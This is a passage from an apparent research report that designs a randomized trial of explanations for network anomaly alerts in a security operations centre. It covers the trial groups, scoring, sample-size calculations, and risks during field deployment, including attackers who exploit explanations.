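| 3 | An attack, such as data theft | Escalate |
| 4 | Something new but harmless, such as a backup client or software update | Close |
| 2 | A measurement fault, such as a changed timeout | Close and report the fault |
| 1 | Ordinary traffic that the detector flagged by mistake | Close |

The researchers would know the causes because they would create most of them, for example by installing the backup client or changing the meter's settings. For attacks, Kersten and colleagues replayed recorded attack traffic into a SOC's sensors, with new timestamps and addresses. But replayed traffic leaves no process log on the computer that supposedly sent it, and an analyst might notice. Running the attacks on real test computers should avoid this problem.

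Experts should also agree in writing on each cause before the trial. Moosmann and colleagues list one of their six cases as a false alarm in a table but call it a true alarm in a footnote, because that computer should never have produced the traffic. The flows should come from a pool of perhaps 80, so the result doesn't depend on ten unusual examples.

The trial would randomly assign each analyst to one of four groups:

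- **Score only:** the classifier's label, the OOD score and the threshold.
- **Attribution:** the same, plus the features that contributed most to the score.
- **Full explanation:** all six items of a usable explanation, including the reference, possible causes and next check.
- **Plausible but wrong explanation:** full explanations, but with false causes for three of the ten flows. Two would present attacks as harmless software, and one would present a backup as theft.

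If all the explanations in the last group were wrong, analysts would soon stop believing them. Researchers should warn both groups with full explanations beforehand that some may contain errors.

All analysts in the trial need the same access to logs, computer histories and change tickets. Otherwise, the trial would mainly show that analysts do better with more information. Each analyst should stay in one group, because someone who learns to check other computers from a full explanation would probably keep checking them when given only a score.

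The main outcome would be the share of correct decisions, but that can hide important differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found similar accuracy with and without AI recommendations, although the recommendations made people settle for less evidence. Suppose two groups each judge 30 attacks and 70 harmless flows. One misses 5 attacks and needlessly escalates 20 harmless flows, while the other misses 20 attacks and needlessly escalates 5 harmless flows. Both are right 75% of the time. If a missed attack is weighted ten times as heavily as a needless escalation, the ratio Chowdhury and Tanvir use, the first group's mistakes total 70 points and the second's total 205.

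The trial should report missed attacks and needless escalations separately, along with the time analysts spend on each flow. Analysts should also write down what they think caused each flow, and people who don't know which group an analyst was in should mark the answers.

To measure confidence, the researchers would ask each analyst for the probability *p* that their decision was right. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A decision made with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01 if it was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. The researchers could also check whether decisions made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. An explanation that made analysts less confident in their mistakes would be useful even if it didn't prevent them, because a doubtful analyst is more likely to ask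 a colleague.

Comparing separate groups of analysts is better than asking each analyst for a decision before and after the explanation, as *Stuck on Suggestions* did. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance, so asking for an initial decision would weaken the effect the trial is meant to measure.

### How many analysts it would take

Suppose analysts are right 60% of the time with only a score, and the researchers want to detect an improvement to 75%. They accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is

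*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25] / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

or about 150. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance.

Ten decisions by one analyst aren't independent, because a skilled analyst will tend to get more of them right. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 for no more alike than different people's to 1 for identical. With a correlation of 0.1 and ten decisions each, the required number rises by a factor of

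1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The trial then needs 150 × 1.9 = 285 decisions per group, or 29 analysts. Four groups need 116.

The SOC that worked with Kersten and colleagues takes on two to nine junior analysts each semester, so a trial this large would need all the new recruits from at least 13 such SOCs. Researchers can recruit this many professionals, as Bono did with 167 participants, but outside analysts would need time to learn the network.

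If the assumed correlation were 0.2, each group would need 42 analysts instead of 29. At the original correlation, giving each analyst 20 flows would reduce the 29 to 22, but no number of flows could reduce it below 15, because the trial still has to sample enough different people.

The calculation covers one comparison, which should be between the score alone and the full explanation. Making three comparisons with the score-only group, and dividing the 5% significance level by three to allow for them, would raise the number of analysts needed to 38 per group. Detecting smaller differences takes many more analysts. If attributions alone brought analysts to 70%, showing that full explanations raised this to 75% would take nearly 240 analysts per group.

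Missed attacks would also be difficult to measure precisely. With 29 analysts, the trial would yield only 58 decisions about attacks with falsely reassuring explanations. Comparing these with decisions about the same attacks in the score-only group could detect a rise in the share missed from 17% to about 41%, so the trial could probably find an effect as large as Bono's. Detecting a rise to 25% would require more than 220 analysts per group, but a rise of that size would still matter a great deal to a SOC.

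### What a field deployment must add

In a trial, analysts concentrate on ten flows, three of which are attacks, whereas during a shift they may see hundreds of alerts and no attacks. A deployment must therefore show that analysts open the explanations and that the SOC saves time even after counting the hours engineers spend maintaining the log searches. In the Sandia deployment, Nyre-Yu and colleagues found that analysts made little use of the explanations and were no more accurate in their decisions.

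A SOC could turn explanations on and off in randomly chosen weeks and compare the backlog, the time per alert and the number of alerts reopened later. It should also try simpler improvements such as better alert sorting, which might help more than better explanations would. In Bono's trial, about 83% of the gain in attacks found per minute came from the agent sorting the emails and removing those it considered harmless, and 17% came from showing analysts its verdicts and reasons.

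Successful attacks are too rare for a SOC to rely on them to measure missed attacks. The NCSA had only 11 in more than four years. The SOC would instead need to run harmless simulated attacks among real traffic, with someone ready to stop an unnecessary response.

Explanations may also get worse over several months. The reference traffic becomes outdated, employees install new programs, and retraining can change which features the detector uses. Analysts who have seen many correct explanations may also stop checking them. A deployment should last at least six months and include new test flows with known causes every month. Some of these flows should come with a deliberately wrong explanation, so that the SOC can measure whether analysts accept wrong explanations more often in the sixth month than in the first.

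Attackers will also adapt. A thief who can't avoid the detector may try to get the theft explained as something harmless. For example, they could wait for a software rollout and upload stolen files to the cloud provider it uses. The explanation might then include the accurate detail that many other computers uploaded data to that provider at the same time, which would make the theft look like part of the rollout.

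Before relying on explanations, a SOC should have its own security testers try such tricks with full knowledge of how the tool works. It should then compare how many simulated thefts analysts dismiss when they see the explanation and when they see only the score. If they dismiss more with the explanation, attackers can use it against the SOC, even if it performed well in the laboratory.
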